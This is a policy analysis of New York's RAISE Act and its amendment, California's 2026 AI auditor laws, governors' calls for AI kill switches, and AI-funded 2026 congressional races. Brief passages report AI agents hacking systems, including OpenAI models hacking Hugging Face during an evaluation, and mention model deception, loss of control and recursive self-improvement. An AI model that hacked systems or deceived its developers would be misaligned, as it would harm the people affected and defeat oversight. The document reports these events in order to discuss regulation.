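MLex, a news service on regulation, said the bill was modeled on the one Newsom had vetoed. It applied to companies that had trained at least one frontier model and spent more than $100 million on computing, according to PolicyRisk's *Relates to the training and use of artificial intelligence frontier models*. These companies had to write a safety plan before releasing a model, publish a redacted copy, keep records of their tests and report safety incidents within 72 hours. They could not release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage. The maximum penalties were $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, about what SB 1047 would have allowed for a $100 million model.

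The sponsors had avoided some of the fights that took place in California. A June 3 draft published by the New York State Senate had no shutdown requirement. Under the draft, a developer was responsible for harm inflicted by another person only if the developer had made that harm "substantially easier or more likely". This partly addressed Fei-Fei Li and Zoe Lofgren's concern for developers who publish their models' weights, though a company that released a model able to help build a weapon would still have been exposed to liability. The draft also covered smaller models distilled from a frontier model, which would have closed part of the gap Newsom criticized in his veto message.

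That draft still required yearly independent audits and protected whistleblowers, including contractors and unpaid advisers. Six days later the sponsors amended the bill again, and the version that passed had neither provision. Bores said that New York's labor law already covered "most (if not all)" of the conduct in the whistleblower section, according to MultiState's *New York Governor Must Decide Fate of AI Safety Bill*. His argument was reasonable, because that law protects employees who report a substantial danger to public health or safety even when the danger breaks no law. Nothing similar replaced the audits, which California's expert group endorsed in its report a few days after the vote.

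### A vote with almost no party gap

The Senate passed the bill 58–1. The official transcript, New York State Senate's *Regular Session* (2025), also records a party-line vote on a tax bill close to the RAISE Act on that day's calendar, with 38 Democrats in favor and 21 Republicans against. Assuming the same 59 senators voted on the RAISE Act, Democratic support was 5 percentage points higher than Republican support if the one dissenter was a Republican, and 3 points lower if the dissenter was a Democrat. In the California Assembly, Democratic support among members who voted was 69 points higher than Republican support on SB 1047 and 64 points higher on SB 53.

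Republicans had also signed on to the bill, which none had done for SB 1047. The New York State Senate (2025) lists George Borrello and Anthony Palumbo among the bill's sponsors, and FastDemocracy's *Relates to the training and use of artificial intelligence frontier models* lists Keith Brown and Michael Tannousis among its Assembly sponsors.

As Andrews pointed out in *NY sends AI frontier model bill to the governor's desk*, New York's Senate voted while Congress was considering blocking state AI laws. Three weeks earlier, House Republicans had passed the ten-year moratorium. At least 20 Republican state senators then voted for the kind of law their party's members of Congress wanted to stop. Their votes are hard to reconcile with the party explanation, and they also count against the jurisdiction explanation, at least for state legislators.

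However, the vote is weaker evidence of enthusiasm than it looks, because lopsided votes are normal in Albany. In one stretch of the calendar that day, the Senate voted on 20 bills, and 13 of them drew at most one no vote. Some senators also vote for bills they expect to change later. James Skoufis, a Democrat, voted that evening for a bill on kratom, a plant-based drug, while noting that it had "technical issues" for legislators to fix with the governor. A senator with doubts about the RAISE Act could also have voted for it expecting later changes.

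The Senate passed the weakened version on January 28, 2026, again by 58–1, according to PolicyRisk. President Trump had by then ordered his administration to challenge state AI laws, but the vote doesn't show whether Republicans still supported the act. The tougher version was already law and would have stayed in force if the weaker one had failed, so even a senator who disliked all AI regulation had good reason to vote yes. The June vote is therefore the better measure of Republican support.

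### How Hochul signed a bill and changed it

A New York governor who likes only part of a bill can negotiate a "chapter amendment", so called because each new law becomes a numbered chapter of that year's laws. The governor signs the bill as it passed, and the Legislature promises to amend the law with a second bill early in the next session. The promise isn't legally binding, but legislators have a strong reason to keep it because they will need the governor's signature on other bills.

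Hochul also had more time to bargain than Newsom, who had a month. The Legislature did not formally deliver the bill to her until December 9, six months after passing it. The bill would have died if she had not signed it by the end of the year.

Hochul first proposed replacing nearly all of the RAISE Act with text based on California's SB 53. Legislators resisted, and the two sides agreed on a version that started from the California law but kept several of New York's provisions. *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation* (Berman and Oberfield, 2025) quotes her approval message, in which she objected that the original bill imposed "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity". Her objection was fair, since phrases such as "unreasonable risk" leave a great deal to the courts, but vague wording did not justify cutting the penalties by 90 percent.

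| | As passed in June 2025 | As amended in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of frontier models that had spent over $100 million on computing | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Most duties apply only above $500 million in annual revenue |
| Release of dangerous models | Prohibited if the risk of critical harm was unreasonable | No prohibition. Developers must publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks |
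| Size of harm | At least 100 people killed or seriously injured, or $1 billion of damage | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion of damage |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours, or 24 if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| Oversight | Attorney general and the state's homeland security division | Attorney general and a new office in the Department of Financial Services, paid for by large developers |
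| Penalties | Up to $10 million, then $30 million | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| Start date | 90 days after signing | January 1, 2027 |

The RAISE Act's biggest loss was its ban on releasing dangerous models. Edwards (2026) wrote in *Governor Hochul Now Thinks NY May Need a 'Kill Switch' for AI* that companies now only have to provide a warning in their safety plans. As with SB 53, a company can comply by following a weak plan.

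Some changes made the bill stricter. The new law lowers the number of casualties that counts as a catastrophe. It also creates an oversight office, which neither the June bill nor SB 53 did. Large developers must register with the office and send it an assessment of catastrophic risks every quarter, according to Spangler's *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (2026). The office will also publish yearly reports and recommend changes to the law. In California, incident reports go to an emergency agency that has many other jobs.

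MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) lists the 72-hour reporting deadline among the provisions that survived. The deadline is much shorter than California's usual 15 days, but it applies only to incidents the law covers, and New York's definition of a safety incident has much the same gap as California's. It covers a loss of control over a model only if someone is killed or injured, and a model's deception of its developer only outside evaluations. The 2026 hack of Hugging Face by OpenAI's models happened during an evaluation and injured nobody, so New York's law would probably not have required a report either. The June 3 draft might have, because it defined a safety incident much as SB 1047 did.

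The Assembly passed the amendments on March 11, 2026, and Hochul signed them on March 27. The original act had taken effect on March 19, 90 days after she signed it, so New York nominally had a ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models for eight days.

### Lobbying and reactions

Business groups told MLex in June 2025 that they would take their concerns to Hochul. They had little reason to keep lobbying legislators, who had just passed the bill almost unanimously. Ha's *New York Governor Kathy Hochul signs RAISE Act to regulate AI safety* (2025) reported that Hochul proposed her changes after the technology industry lobbied. The sponsors' announcement, New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025), said this lobbying cost millions of dollars and presented the law as a victory over it. That was a generous description of the final deal, but it had some basis,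 since Hochul had wanted to replace even more of the sponsors' text.

OpenAI and Anthropic supported the law once Hochul had signed it. Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of external affairs, said the two states' laws "should inspire Congress to build on them". But in November 2025, before OpenAI gave its support, a super PAC network backed by Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had announced that it would oppose the law's sponsor, Bores, in his run for Congress.

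Hochul signed the act eight days after Trump's executive order. She said it created "a unified benchmark among the country's leading tech states" while the federal government lagged behind, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*. This was a clever answer to the complaint that companies would face a patchwork of state laws, because two large states with similar rules come close to a national standard. It also suggests that she did not think Congress alone should regulate frontier AI. But in September 2026, a White House official told Spangler that "the most restrictive States" should not dictate national policy.

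The law's approach also won some approval on the right. AEI, a conservative think tank, concluded in October 2026 that mandatory transparency, which California, New York and Illinois had adopted, was "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. Its praise did not extend to the release ban Hochul had removed.

### Office or industry

Legislators in California and New York passed bills that would have barred companies from releasing unreasonably dangerous models. Companies lobbied the governors, who rejected that ban and later approved laws centered on disclosure. Newsom vetoed California's bill and approved a disclosure law the following year, while Hochul secured the change in a single negotiation.

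Part of the reason is that Hochul could copy SB 53, which had not driven companies away, while Newsom had no such model in 2024. New York's custom of chapter amendments also made a compromise easier. Newsom could have signed SB 1047 and asked for later corrections, but he had no agreement with Wiener on what those would be.

Hochul's decision depended on Newsom's, so the two are not independent examples of how governors behave. New York therefore adds less to the evidence from California than an independent decision would have.

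The offices they held explain the difference between New York's legislators and Hochul better than ties to the technology industry do. The legislators also have technology companies and investors among their constituents and donors, yet almost every senator voted for the tougher bill. If industry ties decided people's positions, more of them should have voted no. Hochul answered for the whole state's economy, and her administration would have to enforce whatever she signed. She was also trying to attract AI research. The amended law exempts Empire AI, a state-backed computing consortium, and she later launched an AI research center at Binghamton with $55 million in backing, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026).

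The industry explanation better accounts for what Hochul changed. She removed the release ban and reduced the large penalties, the two parts that would have cost companies most. Companies lobby governors because one person can change or stop a bill, so the two explanations work together. But the contrast between the branches may be smaller than the votes suggest. Legislators who expected Hochul to demand amendments could support a strict bill without the strict version becoming law.

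Hochul later changed her position without changing her job, which provides a further test of these explanations. On September 21, 2026, with Bores and Gounardes beside her, she said New York might need an AI "kill switch" to turn off a model in an emergency. SB 1047 had included a limited version of this power, and she had not asked for one in 2025. Edwards called it "a significant about-face". She spoke after that summer's hacks by AI agents, weeks after several AI executives had called for an industrywide slowdown, and six weeks before New York's election for governor. The industry explanation can explain the change, since the companies had moved first, and so can the office explanation, since voters had new reasons to worry, but she may simply have learned from the hacks.

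In July, Hochul also signed an executive order stopping construction of large data centers for a year. That order is better evidence of which explanation is right. AI companies need those centers, so a governor who followed the industry's lead would have been unlikely to sign it, while one worried about voters had more reason to, especially in an election year.

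## California's 2026 AI laws and the Democrats who changed position

Newsom took up the idea of a kill switch on September 18, 2026, three days before Hochul did. He told two state agencies to work out how California could require AI developers to build one and submit to outside checks. SB 1047 would have required both. On September 9, he had signed SB 813 and AB 1405, two laws on AI auditors, but neither requires developers to undergo an audit.

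### What SB 813 and AB 1405 do

SB 813, by the Democratic state senator Jerry McNerney, creates a class of approved auditors called independent verification organizations. The state's Government Operations Agency will approve auditors that have shown they can assess an AI system's risks and choose sound ways to measure them. Companies, universities, nonprofits and individuals can apply. The agency has until January 1, 2028, to publish its criteria, according to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). It must consult working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

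Applicants have to describe the tests and methods they plan to use. The agency will consider whether they have enough technical staff and whether they are independent of the companies they assess. Those companies may still pay them at market rates, as long as the fee does not depend on the result. That rules out the most obvious conflict of interest, but an auditor who wants repeat business still has a reason to please the client.

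AB 1405, by Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, covers auditors more generally. According to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), the agency must set up a registry of AI auditors by January 1, 2029, and from that date only registered auditors may audit the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law. The agency expected an earlier version of the bill to cost $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025).

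In July 2026, no California law required an independent audit of an AI system. SB 813 expressly leaves developers free to release and operate AI systems in California without hiring an auditor. AB 1405 restricts who may do certain audits but doesn't require anyone to have one. StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) is therefore misleading when it refers to California's "new audit requirements".

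The Legislature had tried several times to pass such a requirement. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) lists audit mandates that appeared in earlier versions of SB 53 and of bills on companion chatbots and health care, but not in later ones. The committee's staff thought the mandates were dropped because companies objected, less to audits themselves than to auditors whose competence nobody had established. In a letter against AB 1405, the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and two other trade associations had called the supply of AI auditors "virtually non-existent" and complained that auditors had no common standards or professional discipline.

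That may be too generous to the trade associations, since two of them then objected to SB 813 as well. But the problem they described was real, and the two laws should make it harder to cite against compulsory audits. The laws can therefore be seen as preparation for a mandate. On their own they will change little, because a developer with something to hide can decline to hire an auditor.

### From a liability shield to no change in liability

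McNerney's first AI version of SB 813, in 2025, was almost the opposite of SB 1047. Private organizations would have certified AI models as safe, and certification would have protected developers and users against lawsuits for injury or property damage unless they had caused the harm intentionally.

A Senate committee analysis from that year, which CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) reproduces, strongly criticized this. Its example was a taxi company that notices safety problems in certified self-driving software but puts the cars on the road anyway, and one of them kills a pedestrian. The pedestrian's family could not have sued the company or the developer. The analysis described SB 1047 as "a floor for AI governance, albeit one that many thought too high", and the new bill as a ceiling, because developers would do just enough to stay certified. It also warned that certifiers competing for customers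 would lower their standards.

The Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Chamber of Progress opposed this version even though it would have protected their members from lawsuits. Trial lawyers and consumer groups opposed it because of that protection. McNerney first weakened the protection to a presumption that a certified developer had taken reasonable care, which a victim could rebut with evidence. Later versions omitted the presumption. Under the law as signed, a court may consider an audit as evidence but need not treat it as decisive, and a company is not liable merely for failing to meet one of the agency's standards.

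The 2026 laws neither restore SB 1047's duty of reasonable care nor reduce the liability that developers already face under tort law.

### The votes

LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026) lists three sponsors of SB 813, all Democrats. FastDemocracy's *SB 813* (2026) records that the Senate first passed the bill 31 to 7 on January 27, 2026. On August 30, the Senate accepted the Assembly's changes 37 to 0.

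These totals aren't broken down by party. If Democrats still held 30 of the 40 seats, as in 2025, at least one Republican voted yes in January and at least seven did in August. The January totals would be consistent with every Democrat and one Republican voting yes and seven Republicans voting no. Among those who voted, the share voting yes would then have been 88 percentage points higher for Democrats than for Republicans. In August there was no gap because nobody voted no.

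This reverses the pattern of SB 1047 and SB 53, which Republican senators let through at first and opposed on the final vote. Those bills had gained opponents or new duties between votes, while SB 813 became milder. Legislators removed a proposed seven-member commission on AI standards and, after July, added explicit language that nobody had to hire an auditor. The summer's hacks by AI agents also came between the two votes and may have made some Republicans more willing to support AI oversight. The vote totals don't show how much either contributed.

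AB 1405 also passed its first vote easily. In June 2025, 62 Assembly members voted for an earlier version, including the Republicans Greg Wallis and Juan Alanis, according to FastDemocracy's *AB 1405* (2025). The four Democrats still in the Assembly who had voted against SB 1047 (Jasmeet Bains, Jacqui Irwin, Cottie Petrie-Norris and Avelino Valencia) all voted yes. So did the four still there who had been present but not voted in 2024. They were willing to regulate auditors, which would cost developers little. But the bill sat in the Senate Appropriations Committee from August 2025 until the summer of 2026, so support on the Assembly floor had not been enough to make it a priority.

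### Newsom's order and the November recommendations

Newsom's executive order N-9-26 gave the Government Operations Agency and the Office of Emergency Services until November 16 to recommend changes in state law (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*), but it imposed nothing on AI companies. Newsom wanted advice on how to require a kill switch, outside evaluations, and independent checks of the safety frameworks that companies publish under SB 53. He also asked for incident reports to cover "a range of loss-of-control incidents", which SB 53 had missed that summer. He told agencies to carry out SB 813 and AB 1405 faster and raised the possibility of a special legislative session.

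The agencies' recommendations, published on November 18, go well beyond the laws Newsom had just signed. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) summarizes them. The table compares them with the 2026 laws and SB 1047.

| SB 1047 | SB 813 and AB 1405 | November 2026 recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly independent audits | Approval and registration of auditors, with no duty to hire one | Compulsory independent testing and verification during training, development and deployment |
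| Developers able to shut down models they control | Nothing | Verified shutdown protocols, and state power to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency |
| Incident reports even if nobody is hurt | Nothing | Wider incident reports |
| A state regulator, dropped in August 2024 | The agency sets criteria for auditors only | The state sets minimum safety standards for developers |
| Duty of reasonable care, with damages and large penalties | No new liability | Not among the proposals Newsom announced |

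The recommendations on shutdown are stronger than SB 1047, under which the attorney general would have needed a court order to force one. They also include a power, absent from SB 1047, to cap recursive self-improvement, which means using AI to design more powerful AI with little or no human input. Recursive self-improvement had become a more pressing concern by November. Newsroom America reported that many people took a new study by the research group METR as evidence that Anthropic had achieved it.

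Liability is missing. A regulator with auditors and emergency powers tries to prevent a disaster, whereas liability makes a company pay afterward and so gives it a reason to look for dangers the regulator has not thought of. In 2024, Anthropic wanted legislators to rely mainly on liability because nobody yet knew what the state should require. The November recommendations rely much more on the state's ability to write good standards.

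The Governor of California's *What they are saying* (2026) collects reactions to the report. Newsom's office chose them, so they don't show what opinion was in general. AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes audits of frontier AI, welcomed a proposal to cover companies that spend heavily on AI research, whatever their revenue. This would include well-funded developers with few customers, which SB 53 mostly exempts. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, noted that the report lets the Legislature decide who chooses the auditors and who pays them. Those decisions may affect the auditors' independence more than any others.

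Newsom will not make them, because he leaves office in January 2027. His successor, the Democrat Xavier Becerra, promised to work quickly with the Legislature on standards, independent verification, incident reporting and "real shutdown authority". "The companies building this technology do not get to grade their own safety," he said. Becerra made this promise before he had to balance a state budget, and he will face the same dependence on wealthy taxpayers that Newsom did. His first year will therefore be a good test of whether governors are bound to be softer on AI companies than legislators are.

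### OpenAI, Anthropic and the trade associations

OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed SB 813 and AB 1405, according to *Newsom's big AI swings put 2028 in focus* (Curi, 2026). OpenAI had previously opposed SB 1047 and lobbied against SB 53. Xinhua reported that on the day Newsom signed the two 2026 bills, OpenAI supported them and also asked Congress for "mandatory, capability-based" safety requirements. It still wanted federal rules but no longer treated them as a reason to oppose state ones.

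These two laws impose no requirements on OpenAI, so its positions on legislation in Illinois and Massachusetts are better evidence of its willingness to be regulated. In July 2026, Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois, a Democrat, signed a law much like SB 53 that also requires yearly independent audits of developers with more than $500 million in revenue. The auditors get access to the materials they need and report on whether the company has complied. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the law. A bill in the Massachusetts Senate would go further and require independent evaluations of the models themselves every four months. Curi reported that Anthropic backed this bill, while OpenAI backed a narrower version.

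An auditor in Illinois could find that a company had fully followed its safety plan even if the plan was poor, while an evaluator in Massachusetts could find that the model itself was dangerous. The two companies agreed on the Illinois audits but disagreed on the Massachusetts evaluations, so they were still divided over how far regulation should go, as they had been over SB 1047.

Anthropic's position had also changed. In July 2024 it asked California to drop most pre-harm enforcement from SB 1047. In a June 2026 essay quoted by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, Dario Amodei compared frontier models to airplanes and said the government should be able to block or reverse the release of unsafe models. He also wanted mandatory outside testing for cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three dangers. These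 proposals are closer to Wiener's original version of SB 1047 than to the changes Anthropic requested. In March 2024 the company had predicted that the law would eventually require outside testing, but thought it was too early to say what the tests should be. Amodei said he had changed his position because the risks were now "clearly here".

The trade associations changed their positions much less. In July, TechNet opposed SB 813 because California's definitions would add to a patchwork of state rules, and it pointed to similar proposals in Ohio and Connecticut. The California Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill unless legislators amended it, arguing that seven commissioners could not know enough about hospitals, banks, power grids and everything else that uses AI. Legislators then dropped the commission. The Business Software Alliance opposed both bills because national and international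 standards were still developing.

Encode and the Secure AI Project, safety advocates that had sponsored SB 53, supported SB 813 only if legislators amended it, and Encode objected to letting the governor appoint most of the commission. By September 2026, the two best-known frontier developers were on the same side as Newsom and against associations that represent much of the technology industry. Anyone who attributes a politician's position to "industry" therefore has to specify which part of the industry the politician was listening to.

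### Newsom, Khanna, Lofgren and Pelosi

Newsom changed his position on what the state should require. His 2024 veto message had not specifically criticized audits or the shutdown rule, so he could take up both ideas without contradicting its text.

Newsom presented his position as consistent. "The concerns raised in recent incidents reinforce what California has long recognized," he said when he signed the two bills, according to StateScoop. That statement omits his veto of the state's first attempt to require outside audits of frontier developers. Kuang called the order a "change of tune".

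The best defense of Newsom's change of position is that he thought the danger was speculative in 2024 and asked for evidence, and the hacks in the summer of 2026 provided some. But because he waited, California has no compulsory audits. SB 1047 would have required them from January 2026, before the hacks, and now none can begin until the Legislature passes another law.

Less flattering explanations also fit the facts. OpenAI had asked California for stronger rules four weeks before the order, and frontier developers were already working on ways to shut down their systems, so Newsom risked little conflict with them. He was also a likely candidate for president in 2028, by which time he would no longer depend on the state's tax revenue. The office explanation would predict his caution as governor in 2024 and his boldness as a presidential contender in 2026. It is still hard to tell whether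 ambition or learning led him to act, because the hacks gave him good reasons for both.

Ro Khanna opposed SB 1047 in 2024 and did not change his view of it, but by 2026 he had proposed federal AI legislation. Wiener, who had supported SB 1047, has cited Khanna's legislation as an example of the strong AI regulator he wants, according to Newsroom America.

With his bill, Khanna answers the obvious criticism that he opposed state rules without proposing an alternative. But the bill doesn't show that he opposed SB 1047 in 2024 mainly because it was a state bill, since he also objected to its contents and later defended SB 53, another California bill.

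Zoe Lofgren, like Khanna, had no regrets and still wanted federal rules. The political situation had changed more than her view. In 2024 she could point to a Democratic administration that was working on AI, but by the end of 2025 she was defending the states against a president who wanted to stop them from regulating it.

The evidence that Nancy Pelosi changed her position is indirect. She signed the November 2025 letter defending SB 53, which shows that she accepted some state regulation of frontier models, but not that she came to agree with Wiener about SB 1047.

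Of the four, only Newsom clearly moved toward measures he had previously rejected. The other three were mostly responding to a different president and a different bill.

### A party line in late 2026

National Democrats who might run for president began to sound alike on AI that September. Kamala Harris called for slowing the development of advanced AI, and Pritzker promoted his Illinois law. Governor Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania gave a speech the day before Newsom's order calling for federal rules that require independent oversight and more transparency (Colvin, 2026, *Potential Democratic candidates race to respond to AI threat amid Trump's dismissals*). Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia wanted inspectors in AI laboratories and an international treaty.

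President Trump took the other side, calling the warnings a "HOAX" and describing himself as "the only control or 'guardrails' that AI needs." This gave Democrats a simple contrast they had lacked in 2024, when Joe Biden was president and the best-known opponents of SB 1047 were Democrats. Pritzker, for example, said Trump thought the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, and that "he is neither of those things."

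Democratic and Republican voters had also diverged on AI, though not by much. The Pew Research Center found the two parties about equally worried about AI in 2025, but in its June 2026 poll Democrats were more likely to be worried. Colvin reported that Democrats had grown more alarmed over the previous few years while Republicans had become less concerned.

These Democrats agreed that AI was dangerous and that Trump was wrong about it, but they agreed much less on what to do. Abdul El-Sayed, the party's Senate nominee in Michigan, wanted to halt frontier research and turn AI companies into public benefit corporations, which must pursue a public purpose as well as profit. Senator Mark Kelly of Arizona planned to have AI companies pay for a fund for workers who lose out. Shapiro's existing executive order covered only how his state government used generative AI. Newsom's two new laws were voluntary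 for developers.

Not every Democrat wanted to talk about the subject. In a close House race north of New York City, Cait Conley drew cheers for promising to ban data centers but did not directly mention the broader dangers of AI. Colvin reported that some people in local races feared the kind of spending that AI companies had directed at Alex Bores. Here too, the office a Democrat sought seems to have affected how loudly they spoke, because a presidential candidate gets national attention for a stand on AI, while a House candidate may mainly get a well-funded opponent.

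Republicans were not united behind Trump either. El-Sayed's Republican opponent in Michigan, Mike Rogers, wrote that "we must slow down development of AI" so that the government could catch up. Republican candidates for governor in Pennsylvania and Wisconsin attacked their opponents over data centers, according to Curi. In Congress, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, had drafted the Great American AI Act with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. The draft would block some state laws, but it would also make large frontier developers hire a federally licensed verification organization twice a year, which is more than California requires, even after SB 813.

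Democrats considering a run for president therefore came closest to a party line, and it was mostly about Trump. Their agreement is too recent to judge how firm it is. Democrats find it easier to demand federal regulation when they don't control the federal government, and a Democratic president would have to choose between El-Sayed's halt, Khanna's regulator and Shapiro's call for oversight. Democrats split in 2024, when they held the White House, controlled Sacramento and had to decide on an actual bill.

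## Two congressional races of 2026 in which AI policy divided Democrats

Scott Wiener and Alex Bores, two state legislators who had written laws on frontier models, ran for Congress in 2026. Each sought a retiring Democrat's seat in a heavily Democratic district and faced another Democrat who also favored regulating AI. Wiener won and Bores lost. The races are a useful test of how much AI companies' money and party leaders' endorsements mattered, because party labels can't explain who supported whom.

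### Wiener against Connie Chan in San Francisco

California puts candidates of all parties on one primary ballot and sends the top two to the general election. Wiener's main rivals for Nancy Pelosi's seat were Connie Chan, a member of San Francisco's Board of Supervisors, and Saikat Chakrabarti, a wealthy former software engineer who had worked for Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez. Pelosi stayed out of the race until a few weeks before the June primary, when she endorsed Chan. "I know the Congress, and I know Connie," she said, according to ABC30's *State Sen. Scott Wiener advances to general election* (2026).

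Wiener led Chan 41.3 percent to 28.6 percent in incomplete returns the morning after the primary, Courthouse News reported. He beat her in the general election on November 3, and she conceded the next day, according to The Information's *California Sends AI Safety Lawmaker to Congress*.

Pelosi's endorsement of Chan is poor evidence about AI policy. Despite the 2024 speculation about her daughter and the seat, she backed someone outside her family. She may have preferred Chan or not wanted Wiener, and Chan had not promised to go easier on AI companies.

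KQED's *San Francisco Is Ground Zero for AI* (2026) reported that both candidates wanted AI regulated but disagreed about how. Wiener wanted a strong federal regulator and opposed broad preemption of state laws. At a candidates' forum before Pelosi's endorsement, he also talked about AI's potential to cure disease, according to notes by Barak Gila. Chan said there that her priorities were safety and protecting human workers, and that she would let local governments write their own AI rules. Another candidate wanted rules without too much paperwork, about the closest anyone at the forum came to the industry's case against SB 1047.

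Chan's support for local rules conflicted with SB 53's ban on new city and county rules about catastrophic risk. Wiener and Chan agreed that California need not defer to Congress, but they disagreed about whether San Francisco should leave regulation to the state.

AI became more prominent in the campaign that fall. On September 8, a public outburst by Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon caused widespread alarm that AI companies were "gambling with our lives". *Scott Wiener and Connie Chan both want to rein in AI* (Pho, 2026) reports that campaign workers who had heard only general questions about AI had to prepare for harder ones.

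At a debate on October 1, the candidates clashed over who would regulate AI most aggressively and who was closer to organized labor (Miller (2026), in *Two progressives, one congressional seat*). When they met again on October 13, Wiener said he was the "only candidate" who had actually regulated the industry, and Chan asked how voters could trust him to do it "with integrity, and not just placate the industry" (Zhou (2026), in *Scott Wiener, Connie Chan spar over AI at debate*). They also argued on stage about the San Francisco Public Press's coverage of AI. In the outlet's own account, *Our AI Reporting Reached the Congressional Candidate Debates*, Stoll (2026) wrote that the facts got lost in the exchange.

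### Public First Action's support for Wiener

Chan was referring mainly to Public First Action, a political group that spent more than $3 million to help Wiener. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman from Oklahoma, runs the group and also leads Americans for Responsible Innovation. Carson said Public First Action raised $30 million from nongovernmental organizations before Anthropic gave it $20 million (Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi, 2026, *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud*). By his figures, Anthropic had supplied about 40 percent of the $50 million total.

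The group had spent only $500,000 on Wiener when his campaign released a chatbot that parodied Chan. Her campaign responded that he was "bought and paid for by Big AI", Gazetteer SF reported. Before the primary, Chakrabarti had made the more specific accusation that Wiener had worked with the AI lobby "to water down AI regulations in California" and that a huge super PAC was his reward, according to New India Abroad. A super PAC is a committee that can spend unlimited amounts on elections but can't give money to candidates.

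Chakrabarti was right that SB 53 had become weaker after the industry lobbied. But Carson had little reason to reward anyone for weakening it, since his nonprofit had publicly complained that the law did too little. A reward from Anthropic is somewhat more plausible because the company had endorsed SB 53, but by 2026 it was asking for stricter rules than Wiener had managed to pass.

Wiener answered Chan by pointing to his record of regulating AI, which was a good answer about the past. He wrote SB 1047 over the objections of most large developers and before Public First Action existed, so the money cannot have bought that bill. But Chan was asking about the future, which can't be fully predicted from his record. Her worry was most reasonable on subjects where Anthropic and the public might want different things, such as what AI companies should pay workers who lose their jobs.

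### Alex Bores in New York's 12th district

Bores, the Assembly sponsor of the RAISE Act, ran for the Manhattan seat that Jerry Nadler was giving up. He had been a computer engineer and had worked for Palantir, a data analysis company, which he said he left because of its work on immigration enforcement. His main opponent in the Democratic primary was Micah Lasher, another member of the State Assembly. The eight candidates on the ballot also included Jack Schlossberg, a grandson of President Kennedy. NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler's Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary* reports Lasher's victory.

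The campaign against Bores came from Leading the Future, a super PAC that started in August 2025 with more than $100 million. Its backers included Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and the AI company Perplexity, according to *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026). Brown and colleagues also name Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale, and describe him, Brockman and the investor Marc Andreessen as major donors to Trump.

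Leading the Future had already spent $1.1 million on ads and messages attacking Bores by February 19, 2026, when Public First Action's Democratic arm was entering the race with $450,000 to support him (Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic-Backed Group Jumps Into New York Congressional Race* (2026)). By mid-June, Leading the Future had spent $7.6 million through a subsidiary. Groups partly funded by Anthropic had spent more than $10 million supporting Bores, over $6 million of it from Carson's group. Chris Larsen, a cryptocurrency billionaire who had invested in Anthropic, had pledged about $3.5 million more.

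The final totals were roughly $8 million against Bores and $18 million for him, according to a Politico count that City & State (2026) cited. Rogelberg puts the total for him at $19 million. Larsen said he got involved because of "OpenAI's threats to make examples of candidates" who wanted regulation, which suggests that the attack on Bores prompted some of the spending for him.

The ads show that neither side expected voters to like AI companies. During one break in a televised debate, three of the five commercials were about Bores, Fortune (2026) reported. The first, from Leading the Future's subsidiary Think Big, claimed that corporate interests had "bought and sold" him. In another, a robotic voice introduced itself as the AI super PAC that Trump's biggest donors had created to destroy Bores. The third presented Bores as a champion of the working class. A super PAC funded by AI investors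 thus attacked a candidate for being too close to corporations, which suggests it didn't think Manhattan Democrats wanted less regulation.

Leading the Future officially supported AI regulation but said Congress should take the lead. That doesn't explain well why it opposed Bores, who was running for Congress and promised to regulate AI there. The group also called his views extreme, and it had fought his original RAISE Act before accepting the weaker version. It evidently objected to how much he wanted to require of AI companies, whether through state or federal law.

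Lasher won on June 23 with 39 percent of the vote. In his victory speech he told the two AI companies, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you." He had supported the RAISE Act and now promised to pursue much the same AI policies as Bores. Before the vote, Carson had told Brown and colleagues that his group was comfortable with Lasher and would "win either way."

Leading the Future had spent about $8 million against one supporter of AI regulation, only for another to win the nomination. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) concluded that the result was not "a simple tale of AI super PAC money yielding results". Carson's side could claim more success on policy, but it had spent more than twice as much as Leading the Future and its preferred candidate had lost. Adam Kovacevich, who founded the Chamber of Progress, told Rogelberg that Carson's side had hoped to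 boast of electing "a vocal AI regulation champion".

### AI money on both sides

| | San Francisco | Manhattan |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding vote | General election, November 3 | Democratic primary, June 23 |
| Candidate with Public First Action's support | Scott Wiener | Alex Bores |
| Main opponent | Connie Chan | Micah Lasher |
| Opponent's position on AI | Safety, protection for workers and local rules | Supported the RAISE Act |
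| Retiring member's choice | Chan | Lasher |
| Spending by groups favoring AI regulation | More than $3 million | About $18 million to $19 million |
| Winner | Wiener | Lasher |

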